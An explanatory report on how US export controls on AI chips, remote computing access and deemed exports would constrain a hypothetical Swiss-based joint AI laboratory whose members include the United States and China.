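# Export-control conflicts in a joint AI laboratory with rival member states

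## What a joint lab is and how export controls work

Governments that set up a joint AI laboratory promise one another access to its machines, code and findings. If the United States and China are both members, US law forbids much of that sharing, and Chinese law restricts some of it. Before they choose a site, order hardware or hire anyone, planners need to know which promises the members can lawfully keep.

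A joint lab is a frontier AI laboratory that several governments own and run under an international agreement. A frontier laboratory trains models at or near the limit of current capability. No joint lab has both the United States and China as members, although researchers have published proposals for various kinds of international labs. This report therefore uses an invented example for its calculations. The example lab is in Switzerland, and its members are the United States, China, France and Japan. It has 50,000 H100-class chips, which are processors about as powerful as the H100 that the US company Nvidia introduced for AI data centres in 2022. It employs 1,000 people, 200 of whom are Chinese nationals. Switzerland hosts the lab but is not a member, so five countries' laws affect the lab.

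Cremean (2025) defines export controls as federal regulations that limit how goods, services, technology, information and money cross borders. The US controls on AI chips date from October 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces them, revised them a year later. BIS (2023) said the controls were meant to limit China's access to technology for modernising its armed forces, and it counted AI models trained on advanced chips among the dangers. A lab that trains frontier models with Chinese staff and partly for Chinese use comes close to what these controls exist to prevent, so careful drafting of the lab's founding agreement will not remove the conflict.

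### Which agency controls what

The Commerce Department, through BIS, controls civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The State Department controls weapons and other defence articles, and related technical data and services. Its rules are the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), which are based on the Arms Export Control Act of 1976. The Treasury runs economic sanctions, which Cremean notes focus more on the parties to a deal than on the goods.

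The State Department keeps the US Munitions List, and the Commerce Department keeps the Commerce Control List, where every entry has a code called an export control classification number. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, excludes items that the State Department exclusively controls. It also excludes nuclear reactor equipment, which the Nuclear Regulatory Commission controls, and technology for making special nuclear materials, which the Energy Department controls. A company that cannot tell which rules cover its product may ask State for a formal ruling on jurisdiction or ask BIS for a classification, but BIS's answer does not resolve questions under another agency's rules.

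The Commerce Department's export rules cover nearly everything a civilian AI lab buys or writes. The ITAR apply if the lab's work becomes military.

### Exports, reexports and transfers

An export is any shipment or transmission out of the United States, such as a crate of servers or an email with design files attached. A reexport is the movement of an item covered by the EAR from one foreign country to another, such as a server sent from Taiwan to Switzerland. The EAR treat a shipment that passes through a third country as an export to its final destination.

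An in-country transfer is a change of user or use inside one foreign country. If the example lab handed over 1,000 chips that had been running weather models to a Chinese state company, that would be a transfer under the Bureau of Industry and Security's definitions, even if the chips stayed in the same racks in Switzerland. Showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national can also count as an export to that person's country, which lawyers call a deemed export.

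For years these definitions left a large gap in the controls on remote access to chips. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could therefore lawfully rent time on the same chip in a third country.

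BIS narrowed the gap in November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) works through the chips: it requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre, anywhere in the world, if the sender knows that the data centre will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies with headquarters in Country Group D:5. That group is the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China. (The rules treat Macau the same way. They also now write "SI", for super intelligence, where they used to write "AI", because of an executive order.)

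According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule. Anyone who wants it relaxed for a joint lab would probably have to persuade both, as well as Commerce.

### How an item becomes subject to the EAR

An item is "subject to the EAR" when BIS has jurisdiction over it. Anyone who ships the item or hands it over must then check whether they need a licence.

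Everything physically in the United States is subject to the EAR, including goods that are only passing through. Everything of US origin is also subject to the EAR, wherever it is. For example, a US-made server that has been in Geneva for five years is still subject to the EAR.

The EAR cover foreign-made goods when controlled US parts or software make up more than a set share of their value, known as the *de minimis* level. The limit is usually 25 per cent, but 10 per cent for a few countries such as Iran. If a Swiss-built machine worth $1 million contains $200,000 of controlled US parts, the US share is 20 per cent. The EAR would then ordinarily apply to a sale to Iran but not to a sale to China.

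The EAR sets no minimum share of US content for some goods. A foreign-made product that contains a US part from the main entries of the "600 series", the portion of the Commerce list for military items, stays under the EAR when it goes to a D:5 country, whatever the part is worth. Under the data-centre control of November 2026, reexporters also cannot rely on the minimum shares when they know of a prohibited use, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026).

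For AI chips the foreign direct product rule matters more than any of this, since most of the chips come from factories outside the United States. The rule brings a foreign-made item under the EAR in either of two situations:

- The item is the direct product of specified US technology or software, such as chip-design software.
- The item comes from a plant whose essential equipment is itself the direct product of specified US technology or software. Testing equipment counts.

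The rule has separate versions for Russia, Iran, supercomputers in China, and companies on the Entity List, a US blacklist. The version for advanced computing covers high-end AI chips and the computers that contain them, and it applies to goods bound for anywhere in the world. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this worldwide reach in November 2026 even as it abolished most of the AI Diffusion Rule, a January 2025 licensing scheme that it had never enforced. Leading-edge chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so the advanced computing version covers practically any chip the example lab would want.

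The EAR do not apply to most published technology and software, or to the results of fundamental research that the researchers are free to publish. These exclusions help a university more than they would help a frontier lab, which will want to keep its best methods secret. Once an institution decides to restrict a result, Bureau of Industry and Security rules make it subject to the EAR if it otherwise falls within the regulations' scope.

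### When a licence is necessary

The exporter first looks up the item's code on the control list. The code shows the reasons for control, and for each reason, exports to certain countries need a licence. High-end AI chips have the code 3A090, and the most important reason for controlling them is "regional stability". Since November 2026, they have needed a licence for countries in three groups, D:1, D:4 and D:5, and for five more countries where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Switzerland is not among any of these countries.

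Advanced chips also need a licence if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in a D:5 country, even when the chips go somewhere else. The Swiss subsidiary of a Shanghai company therefore counts as Chinese for this purpose.

End-use controls also apply, and they depend on what somebody will do with the item. They can cover goods that are on no list, as Cremean stresses. An ordinary US-made pump may need no licence for most buyers but still need one if the seller knows it is going to a chemical-weapons plant. The data-centre rule is a control of this type. Several controls can apply to one item at the same time, as the Bureau of Industry and Security notes in its general licensing policy, and satisfying one does not satisfy the rest. A licence exception, where one applies, is a standing permission to export without applying for a licence.

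If no exception fits, the exporter applies for a licence. The regulations usually set out in advance how officials will treat the application, which is called the licence review policy. Under a presumption of approval, officials grant the licence unless they find a reason to refuse. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular deal. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse the licence unless the applicant can show why this deal should be different.

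Whether a shipment has a presumption of approval or denial can depend entirely on ownership. Under *§ 742.6 Regional stability*, a shipment to China of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside an AI processor, has a presumption of approval if neither the recipient nor its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country. The same shipment to a Chinese company has a presumption of denial. This is the June 2026 text in the eCFR, the US government's unofficial but continuously updated online copy of the rules.

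Case-by-case review can also come with heavy conditions. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved some less powerful AI chips for China to case-by-case review. Under the rule, total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of what the seller ships for use in the United States. The recipient must also screen its customers so that unauthorised parties cannot use the chips remotely.

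A joint lab would fit several descriptions because it would be Swiss by location and partly American and partly Chinese by membership. Under the June 2026 text, an application for advanced chips that met the criteria of both the China policy and a milder one fell under the China policy. If the same approach applied to the lab, Chinese membership could make denial of its applications more likely, even with three friendlier governments on the board. How much more likely would depend on whether officials treat the lab as a Chinese entity, and no rule on ownership by several governments settles that.

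According to the same section of the eCFR, only the United States maintains these regional stability controls. France and Japan have their own export laws but have not adopted these controls, and the United States could relax the controls without asking either country.

Export-control rules are hard to read. A company or trade body complained to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) that only a small group of specialists could fully understand the 2022 chip rules. BIS disagreed but later simplified the text.

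### One server, from design to delivery

A company in California designs the processor for a server in the example lab and sends the design files to a chip factory in Taiwan. Sending the files is an export of technology from the United States, so US law applies before any chip is made.

The Taiwanese factory then makes the processor. Although the chip is foreign-made, the foreign direct product rule makes it subject to the EAR because American design technology and equipment went into it.

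Using a French chip designer would not free the lab from the rule, because the factory's equipment is enough to trigger it. Using a Chinese designer would add a further obstacle. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) and related rules require factories and packaging companies to presume that certain advanced logic chips are controlled data-centre chips unless they can show otherwise. Morrison Foerster report that in November 2026 BIS reduced the ways of showing this, depending on where the designer or its parent company is. China could not easily pay its share of the lab's costs in chips designed by a Chinese company and made in a Taiwanese factory.

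An assembler in Taiwan builds the processor into a server, which also falls under the advanced computing version of the rule. Shipping the server to Zurich counts as a reexport, even though it never passes through the United States. Sending the chips to Switzerland does not in itself require a licence, but selling them to this buyer might. The sale needs a licence if the lab counts as having its ultimate parent in China, and a lab owned by four governments has no obvious ultimate parent. The sale also needs a licence if the seller knows that the lab will provide Chinese companies with more than a set amount of computing power.

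US controls still apply after delivery. If the lab starts to supply that much computing to Chinese companies two years later, the Bureau of Industry and Security rule requires the data centre's owner or operator, or whoever else makes the transfer, to obtain a licence. In the example that is probably the lab itself, which may never have signed anything with an American company. US officials may also check on goods abroad after shipment, though they are to respect the host country's law as far as possible. Swiss permission for any of this would be no defence under US law, because under the EAR, complying with foreign law relieves nobody of US obligations. A US licence also does not excuse a breach of Swiss law.

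### What the lab needs and which rules apply

Chips are the most heavily regulated items the lab buys. The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) also added the model weights of certain advanced closed models, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, to the control list. BIS deleted that entry in November 2026 along with most of the framework. Staff face rules about what they may see, and the EAR also restrict some activities of US persons anywhere in the world, including support for weapons of mass destruction and for certain military-intelligence users.

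| What the lab needs | Kind of rule | In the example lab |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Control list, headquarters test, data-centre end-use control, foreign direct product rule | Practically all 50,000 chips are subject to the EAR |
| Software | Control list for some programs; disclosure rules for source code | Depends on the program, its origin and who can read the code |
| Model weights | No list entry of their own since November 2026; end-use controls; arms-export rules for military models | Depends on where and how the lab trains the model and what it is for |
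| Know-how | Technology controls, with an exclusion for most published work and open research | Secret methods are more exposed than published ones |
| People | Deemed-export rules; limits on the activities of US persons | Affects the 200 Chinese staff, other foreign staff and every American |

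## Getting the chips: where the lab can be built and who may use them

Nearly all of the example lab's 50,000 chips are subject to the EAR wherever they are, but whether they need a licence depends on the site. A data centre in Virginia needs no export licence for its chips, while one in Shanghai needs a licence for all of them. In Zurich, it depends on who owns the lab and who uses the machines, and the rules were not written for a lab owned by several governments.

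### In the United States

Chips shipped from a Taiwanese factory to Virginia are an import, and the EAR's licensing rules cover only exports, reexports and in-country transfers abroad. Chinese part-ownership of the lab would not change that. In May 2026 BIS issued guidance on the licence requirement for chips going to companies with Chinese headquarters or parents. Quartz (2026) reported that the requirement covers every destination outside the United States.

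Chinese members could also log in from Beijing. The advisory opinions of 2009 and 2014 held that supplying computing power over a network is not subject to the EAR, and they still seem to protect a data centre on US soil. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* describes related opinions on software, in which BIS found no export if a foreign user ran a program on an American server but could not download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Wiley thinks the rule of November 2026 narrows the old position considerably but does not overturn it.

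The new rule does this by controlling chip shipments according to how the data centre will use them. It applies to data centres "wherever located", which could be read to include Virginia. But the Bureau of Industry and Security describes its target as overseas data centres, and the licence requirement applies only when someone exports, reexports or transfers a chip. On that reading, a Chinese company could use 10,000 of the lab's chips without a chip licence in Virginia, but not in Zurich. This is an inference from the definitions, and it is a strange result for a rule meant to keep US computing power away from Chinese companies. Perhaps officials worry less about machines they can inspect and switch off. Some members of Congress want to control remote access by statute, which might close the gap.

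China would object to those same powers. It would be paying for machines that a rival government could switch off, its staff would need American visas to visit them, and moving the chips abroad later would count as an export. Although the United States is the easiest site to license, it is probably the one China would be least willing to accept.

### In Switzerland or another third country

If the lab is built outside both rival states, the seller has to check where the chips are going, who is buying them and who will use them.

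Switzerland, France and Japan pass the check on destination. Singapore does not, because it is one of the five countries that BIS added in November 2026 over the risk of diversion. It might otherwise be an obvious host for a lab with American and Chinese members, but advanced chips now need a licence to go there even if no Chinese company will use them. Chips for companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if regular reports are filed. The reports are monthly, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026), and Morrison Foerster notes that whoever ships or transfers the chips must file them. A lab owned by four governments has no American parent, so it could not use this exemption. An American cloud company that built a data centre in Singapore and rented it to the lab might be able to.

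A host country can also lose its good standing. The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The Bureau of Industry and Security says countries that tolerate evasion may face consequences such as import restrictions and a lower status in the US export-control system. The Swiss government would therefore have its own reasons to watch the lab's list of users, even though Switzerland is not a member.

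The check on the buyer is harder. Officials apply a presumption of denial to buyers that count as Chinese under the November 2023 headquarters test. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed its policy for chips such as Nvidia's H200, but only for users in China or Macau. It expressly kept the presumption of denial for Chinese-owned entities elsewhere.

A Shanghai company can get case-by-case review for H200s it wants to use in Shanghai, but it faces a presumption of denial if it wants them for its subsidiary in Zurich. If US officials decided that the joint lab was a Chinese entity, an application for a Swiss site would therefore face stricter review than one for a Chinese site. BIS expected the January change to bring in about 100 more licence applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they do not face a presumption of denial.

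Even if officials do not treat the lab as Chinese, the seller still has to ask who will use the chips. Before November 2026, who the users were hardly mattered for a Swiss data centre because of the old advisory opinions.

### The November 2026 rule on remote computing

The interim final rule puts the data-centre control into a new section of the EAR, 15 CFR 744.24. Suppliers need a licence if they know a data centre will give more than 12,000,000 units of aggregate total processing performance (TPP) to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. The section covers AI chips, the computers that contain them, and related software and technology. According to Morrison Foerster, it does not cover high-bandwidth memory as a separate product.

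BIS reviews these applications case by case, which is a much better starting point than a presumption of denial. The worst outcome for a joint lab is therefore that officials classify the lab itself as Chinese, which is a bigger problem than having Chinese users.

The requirement depends on what the seller knows, but that would help the lab little, because its founding agreement would presumably be public and every supplier would know that China had a share. The Bureau of Industry and Security also expects data centres, chip factories and exporters to investigate their customers, including whether persons in D:5 countries directly or indirectly own or control them.

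The control also covers later changes of use, which affects when the lab should apply for a licence. Suppose the lab opens with only American, French and Japanese users and plans to admit Chinese companies in its third year. It would need a licence at that point, and if BIS refused, China would have paid for three years towards machines its companies could not use. The members would do better to apply at the start for all the Chinese use they expect.

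Buying servers from a European manufacturer would not help either. A covered US-origin chip inside a French server still falls under this control, because the control has no minimum share of US content.

Data centres that already provided this much computing to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November 2026, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Those that continue without one face "future export restrictions". A new lab has no existing service to protect, but it might rent space from a company that does. If that company missed the deadline, both it and the lab could lose access to new chips. Morrison Foerster adds that BIS made contestable claims in the rule about the legality of earlier data-centre deals with Chinese users. A careful tenant would therefore also check the landlord's past customers.

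There is one exemption by use, for commercial recommender systems such as those that online shops run. A frontier lab gets nothing from it.

The rule is already in force, but BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Governments considering a joint lab could use that time to ask how the rule treats such a lab.

### How many chips reach the threshold

TPP measures how much arithmetic a chip can do in a second, weighted by the length of the numbers it works with:

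TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's top speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation is a multiplication followed by an addition, which is why the formula includes a 2. The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number. A chip's speed varies with bit length, and the highest result counts. The formula ignores the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

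Chip makers usually count the multiplication and the addition separately, so their published figures already include the 2. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 1,979 trillion operations per second with 8-bit numbers, not counting the gain from skipping zeros. Its TPP is therefore:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

A data centre could give Chinese companies access to 757 H100s without passing the threshold (12,000,000 divided by 15,832 is just under 758). The limit is the same for the H200, which has more memory but the same arithmetic speed. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 36,000, so 334 of them would pass the threshold.

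The example lab's 50,000 H100-class chips add up to about 792 million TPP, or 66 times the threshold. If Chinese companies get a fifth of the chips, they have 10,000 chips with about 158 million TPP, or 13 times the threshold. To avoid needing a licence on this ground, the lab would have to limit them to about 1.5 per cent of its chips. If it replaced every chip with a B200, that share would drop to about 0.7 per cent, because the threshold is fixed.

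Meta trained its largest Llama 3.1 model in 2024 on up to 16,000 H100s, about 21 times the 757 that the threshold allows. With 757 chips, Chinese companies could run and test large models and train small ones, but they could not train frontier models.

Two questions about counting could change these results. The first is whether each Chinese company has its own allowance or all of them share one. Wiley describes the threshold as applying to "an entity", while Morrison Foerster refers to "companies". If BIS adds all the Chinese users together, ten companies with 100 chips each would exceed the limit. The word "aggregate" suggests that BIS does add them together, and planners should probably assume so.

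The other question is how to count shared time. TPP measures speed, not how long anyone uses a chip. If one Chinese company got all 50,000 chips for one day a year, it would receive under 0.3 per cent of the lab's yearly computing, much less than 757 chips running all year would provide. But on that day it would have access to 66 times the threshold. If BIS counts peak access, the lab cannot schedule Chinese companies on the whole machine even briefly, and would have to give them a small fixed block of chips instead.

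### Who counts as a Chinese company

Much of China's share would probably go to ministries, universities and state institutes, and some of the lab's work would be for all the members at once. The rule's text settles some of these cases, but planners have to guess how BIS would interpret it in others.

| Who gets more than 12,000,000 TPP | Licence needed for a Swiss site? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| A company with headquarters in Shanghai | Yes | Text of the rule |
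| Its subsidiary in Zurich | Yes | Text: the ultimate parent counts |
| The Shanghai company, through a French reseller | Yes | Text: indirect access counts |
| A university in Beijing | Probably | Inference |
| A Chinese ministry | Probably | Inference |
| The lab's own employees, including Chinese nationals | Probably not | Inference |
| All four members, through one shared model | Unclear | Inference |

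The rule's wording leaves it unclear whether universities and ministries are covered. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to "companies" with headquarters in D:5 countries in its summary of the rule, but uses "entity" in its fuller description of the same control. A university is an entity but not, in ordinary English, a company. A ministry is even less like a company, and it has no "ultimate parent company". The EAR's general definition of "person" expressly includes governments and government agencies, so a lawyer for the lab could argue that BIS would have used that word if it had meant to cover governments.

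The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would have good grounds for applying the rule to Chinese public bodies. When it announced the rule, it said the purpose was to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipping chips, and its stated concerns include military and intelligence uses of AI. It would make little sense to control computing for a Chinese online shop but not for China's defence ministry. Planners should expect officials to treat Chinese public bodies as covered, however the word "company" is best read.

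The lab itself is probably not a Chinese entity, because its headquarters would be in Switzerland and China would be one of four owners. A government is not a parent company in any ordinary sense, and a quarter share would not normally make it one anyway. The argument would be weaker if China held more than half of the votes or the lab had its main office in Beijing. BIS could settle the question with an advisory opinion, and the members should ask for one before they order anything. BIS could still narrow that opinion later, as it did with the 2009 opinion that cloud companies had relied on for almost 18 years.

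The lab has 200 Chinese nationals on its staff, but the test depends on where an organisation has its headquarters and does not mention anyone's nationality. An engineer from Chengdu who works for the lab and runs its experiments is using the lab's computing. If an engineer is on loan from a Chinese AI company, draws a salary there and takes the results home, it looks much more like that company is gaining access to the computing. A lab that wanted to avoid breaching the rule would hire its Chinese staff directly.

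The hardest case is a shared model, which the lab trains on all 50,000 chips and gives to all four members. The rule covers computing that a data centre provides, directly or indirectly, "to or for" a Chinese entity. On the narrow reading, the lab does the computing for itself and shares the product afterwards, so the rule does not apply. On the broad reading, at least part of the computing is "for" China. A quarter of it would be 16 times the threshold, and it might make sense to count all of it, since China receives the whole model.

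If the broad reading is right, the lab is far over the limit however it divides up the computing, and it needs a licence for its main activity. The narrow reading fits the rule's concern with access to chips, but "or for" must cover something that "to" does not, and the natural example is doing a job on a customer's behalf. The lab's case gets weaker as it comes closer to taking orders from its members, so a lab whose own scientists chose what to train would have a better argument than one that trained a model to China's specifications.

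### In China

A site in China needs a licence for every advanced chip. Until January 2026, officials would have reviewed its applications with a presumption of denial. President Trump announced a looser policy on 8 December 2025, according to *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), and BIS added it to the regulations on 15 January 2026. Officials now review an application case by case if the chip has a TPP under 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth (the speed at which it can exchange data with its memory) under 6,500 gigabytes per second.

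The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 gigabytes per second, as do the H100 and AMD's MI325X. The B200 is over both limits. The policy was still in the regulations in June 2026, and BIS mentioned no change to it in its summary of the November rule, so it probably still stands.

Case-by-case review is available only if the exporter certifies a long list of things. The Bureau of Industry and Security asks for evidence on these points among others:

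- Sales to China will not delay any order from a US customer or take factory capacity away from chips for US users.
- Shipments to China and Macau stay within the cap of half of US shipments. For 50,000 H200s, the seller must already have shipped 100,000 in the United States, and more if it has other Chinese buyers.
- The chips are not for military or weapons use, and no military user or blacklisted party will have remote access to them.
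- The site has physical security and screens its users. The exporter must also list the intended remote users from China, Macau, Russia and five other countries.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States has tested samples from every shipment, on US soil.

The ban on military users would probably cause the most trouble. The lab's members would need to agree on which Chinese institutes count as military, and the US government would have the last word because it grants the licence. The blacklist may also grow. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its end-user controls to affiliates at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended the change. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) keeps it on hold through 10 January 2027, so a Chinese participant that is eligible in December 2026 might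 not be eligible a month later.

If the buyer rents out computing, the exporter must also verify that nobody will pass on model weights trained on the chips to users not named in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. If officials saw the lab as a company renting computing to its members, France and Japan could receive a model trained in Shanghai only if the application had named them or BIS agreed.

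Case-by-case review covers only exports from the United States, so a shipment straight from Taiwan to Shanghai still faces a presumption of denial. To qualify, the chips would have to go from Taiwan to the United States for testing and then on to China. *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* notes that a 25 per cent tariff would presumably apply when they enter the United States. The tariff on a $1 billion order would be $250 million.

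A separate end-use control covers supercomputers in China. The EAR define a supercomputer as a system that can perform at least 100 thousand trillion 64-bit operations per second, or twice as many 32-bit operations, within 41,600 cubic feet or less. About 1,500 H100s would reach the 64-bit threshold at Nvidia's top rating, so a Chinese site for the example lab would certainly qualify. In January BIS amended this control too, so that for a specified group of items, an application that qualifies for case-by-case review under the chip policy gets the same review under the supercomputer control. Without that change, officials could have approved an application under one policy and still had to refuse it under the other.

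A Chinese site is therefore possible in principle if the lab needs nothing faster than H200s. The lab could not easily upgrade, however, because a frontier lab needs new chips every year or two, and anything faster than the January limits faces a presumption of denial. BIS may also withdraw a testing laboratory's approval at any time and for any reason, which suspends case-by-case review for its clients until they find another laboratory. The United States would worry about a Chinese site as China does about Virginia, since it could not get the chips back. Beijing also places its own limits on buying American chips.

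### Split between sites

If no single site suits everyone, the members could divide the chips. The simplest way would be to build many small data centres, each under the threshold. But BIS also applies the threshold across "linked data centers", which Morrison Foerster describes as facilities on a network that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. A training run spread over several sites needs such links.

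Unlinked data centres seem to count separately, so on a literal reading the lab could give Chinese companies 10,000 H100s without a licence by spreading them over 14 such sites. No one could train a frontier model on chips divided this way, and BIS would probably call the arrangement evasion.

A more serious plan would put 10,000 H200s in Shanghai for Chinese users and 40,000 chips in Zurich for everyone else. The Shanghai chips would need licences under the January policy and the November rule. If the two sites worked separately, the Zurich chips would not need licences because of who used them. But if the lab linked the sites to train one model, the Chinese companies' 10,000 chips would probably count against the whole network, and the suppliers to Zurich would need licences too.

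The members could also put the lab's seat and its 1,000 staff in Geneva, under Swiss law, and all its chips in Virginia. On the reading of the rules above, the chips would need no licence, and the November rule would not restrict who used them from abroad. Chinese staff in Geneva could therefore run experiments on the Virginia machines, though separate rules govern the code and technical information they could see. China would still have to trust the United States to leave the machines running. The founding agreement could compensate China for that risk, for example with a refund if Washington cut off access, or with a smaller cluster in Zurich on which Chinese companies could use up to 757 H100s.

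## Sharing code, model weights and know-how with staff

If the lab put its chips in Virginia and its staff in Geneva, it would not need most chip licences, but more of its information would come under US law. Anything on a Virginia server is in the United States, so it is subject to the EAR unless an exclusion applies. When an engineer in Geneva opens a file on that server, the lab is exporting the file, even if a colleague in Geneva wrote it. If the servers were in Zurich, much of the same code would not be subject to the EAR.

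Many items subject to the EAR need no licence, so under the rules as they stand in December 2026, a Chinese employee could probably read most of what an AI researcher reads in a normal week. Problems arise mainly with information about chips and with work that might help Chinese military intelligence.

### When showing something counts as exporting it

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* defines a deemed export as the release of technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States, and a deemed reexport as its release in another country to a person from a third country. If the lab shows US chip designs to a Chinese engineer in Zurich, that counts as a reexport from Switzerland to China. The bureau's *Deemed Export FAQs* justify this by saying that nothing discloses design know-how as effectively as working side by side.

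"Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use an item. Source code is the form of a program that people write and read. Deemed exports do not include object code, the compiled form that a machine runs, so the lab may let Chinese staff run a program whose source code it could not show them.

A release happens only when a person's inspection reveals technology or source code, or when people exchange it in speech or writing. A visitor learns nothing controlled by walking past closed server racks, but may do so by reading a circuit design on somebody's screen. Giving someone a password needs the same permission as giving them the file, if the person sharing it knows that a release will follow. The lab would also have to monitor its AI coding assistants, since an assistant with access to the whole code base could reproduce controlled source code for anyone who asked.

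Sending unclassified files abroad does not count as an export if the lab encrypts them end to end to the required standard, gives no third party the means to decrypt them, and does not deliberately store them in a D:5 country. The lab could therefore keep an encrypted backup in France but not in Shanghai.

Before showing a file to an employee in Zurich, the lab would have to ask:

1. Is the file technology or source code that is subject to the EAR?
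2. Will the employee see or hear enough for a release?
3. Is the employee a foreign person from a country other than Switzerland?
4. Would the lab need a US licence to send the same file to that person's country?
5. If so, does an exemption for staff outside the United States apply?

The lab needs a licence under these rules only if the first four answers are yes and the last is no. Most files that an AI researcher handles don't need one, because the answer to the first or fourth question is no.

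### Whose nationality counts

The US Export Administration Regulations (EAR) assign a person to the country where they most recently became a citizen or permanent resident. Birthplace does not matter. In an example from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an Indian citizen with permanent residence in the United Kingdom counts as British, even while visiting Germany. If someone's status is unclear, BIS looks at their family, professional, financial and employment ties.

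US citizens, green card holders, and people with refugee or asylum status in the United States are not foreign persons, so the lab can show them anything it may lawfully hold. In Zurich, the rule also exempts anyone who counts as Swiss. A Chinese engineer who becomes a permanent resident of Switzerland, which usually takes years, would therefore no longer count as Chinese under the rule.

For everyone else, the Bureau of Industry and Security regulations exempt some releases by employers outside the United States, provided the employer is allowed to hold the information. The simplest exemption applies when the information could be sent to the employee's country without a licence or under a licence exception. Another covers regular employees who are nationals only of countries in Country Group A:5, a list of close US partners that includes France, Japan and Switzerland, as long as the release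 happens in one of those countries or in the United States.

The conditions are stricter for Chinese employees. They must be permanent and regular employees, which normally means a job of at least a year, and the lab must have effective procedures against diversion. The release must take place in the United States or in a country where the lab is located or operates. The lab must also meet one of a list of further conditions, only two of which would suit it. The first is that the employee has a security clearance approved by the Swiss government. The second is that the lab screens the employee for "substantive contacts" with D:5 countries, has them sign a non-disclosure agreement, and keeps records that BIS can inspect.

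Under the regulations, nationality alone does not bar access. But an employee with substantive contacts with China is presumed to be a diversion risk unless BIS decides otherwise. Such contacts include regular travel to China, a home there, a salary from there, and continuing contact with Chinese nationals. Few of the 200 Chinese staff could pass this test if they visit their parents every year. On a literal reading, nobody at the lab could pass, because a fifth of their colleagues are Chinese nationals. BIS is unlikely to have had a joint lab in mind when it wrote the test, and the members should ask it for a ruling on how the test would apply.

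Staff on loan from Chinese institutions are in a worse position. A researcher still paid by a Beijing institute has a substantive contact by definition. If that institute is on the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security treats a release to the researcher as a release to the institute. In its example, an Indian scientist on sabbatical from a listed organisation needs a licence even for technology that could otherwise go to India without one. Hiring researchers directly helps here, as it does under the data-centre rule.

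### Running a chip and knowing how to make one

Ordinary use of an H100 releases no chip technology, because a researcher who sends it a training job learns how long the job took and what the model did, but almost nothing about how to design or manufacture the chip.

Berkeley Lab's *Above EAR99*, compliance guidance from a US national laboratory, warns that letting a foreign national use controlled equipment can be a deemed export if it passes on enough "use technology". The EAR's definition of "use" covers operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing, and BIS has traditionally required all six together. An operating manual alone would usually fall short of that, but a full service course for the lab's hardware technicians might meet it.

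Information for developing or producing the chip is more sensitive. The control list has separate entries for technology related to AI chips and to the computers that contain them. The Bureau of Industry and Security says that information needed to make a controlled product stays controlled even when someone uses it for a less advanced one. The lab could not justify showing staff a restricted H100 design document by saying they only wanted to build a slower chip.

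### Sorting the lab's information

Published papers and openly released weights are outside the EAR, and anyone on the staff may read them. Cremean describes the existing controls on AI software as narrow and aimed at niche, closed-weight AI. Unpublished code for preparing data, training a language model or testing it would usually have no entry of its own on the control list, even though it may be among the lab's most valuable secrets. If such code is subject to the EAR, it falls into the residual class EAR99, which needs no licence for China unless an end-use or end-user rule applies.

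Code that staff write in Zurich would usually not be subject to the EAR. The standard 25 per cent limit on US content applies, and only US code that would itself need a licence for China counts towards it. The same limit applies to know-how that mixes Swiss and American material, but the lab must first file a one-time report with BIS and wait 30 days.

Chip designs are different because the advanced computing version of the foreign direct product rule covers technology for AI chips as well as the chips. If a team in Zurich used American software to design a processor for the lab, the design documents would probably be subject to the EAR even though no American had worked on them.

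| Information | Subject to the EAR? | Licence to show it to a Chinese employee in Zurich? |
|---|---|---|
| Published papers and open weights | No | No |
| Training code written in Zurich | Usually not | Usually not |
| Training code written or stored in the United States | Yes, unless an exclusion applies | Usually not |
| Closed weights trained in Zurich | Probably not | Probably not |
| Closed weights trained in Virginia | Yes | Not under the control list since November 2026 |
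| Restricted chip designs and chip makers' source code | Usually | Possibly |
| Know-how for running the cluster | Depends on its source | Usually not, unless it reveals how to build or fully service the machines |

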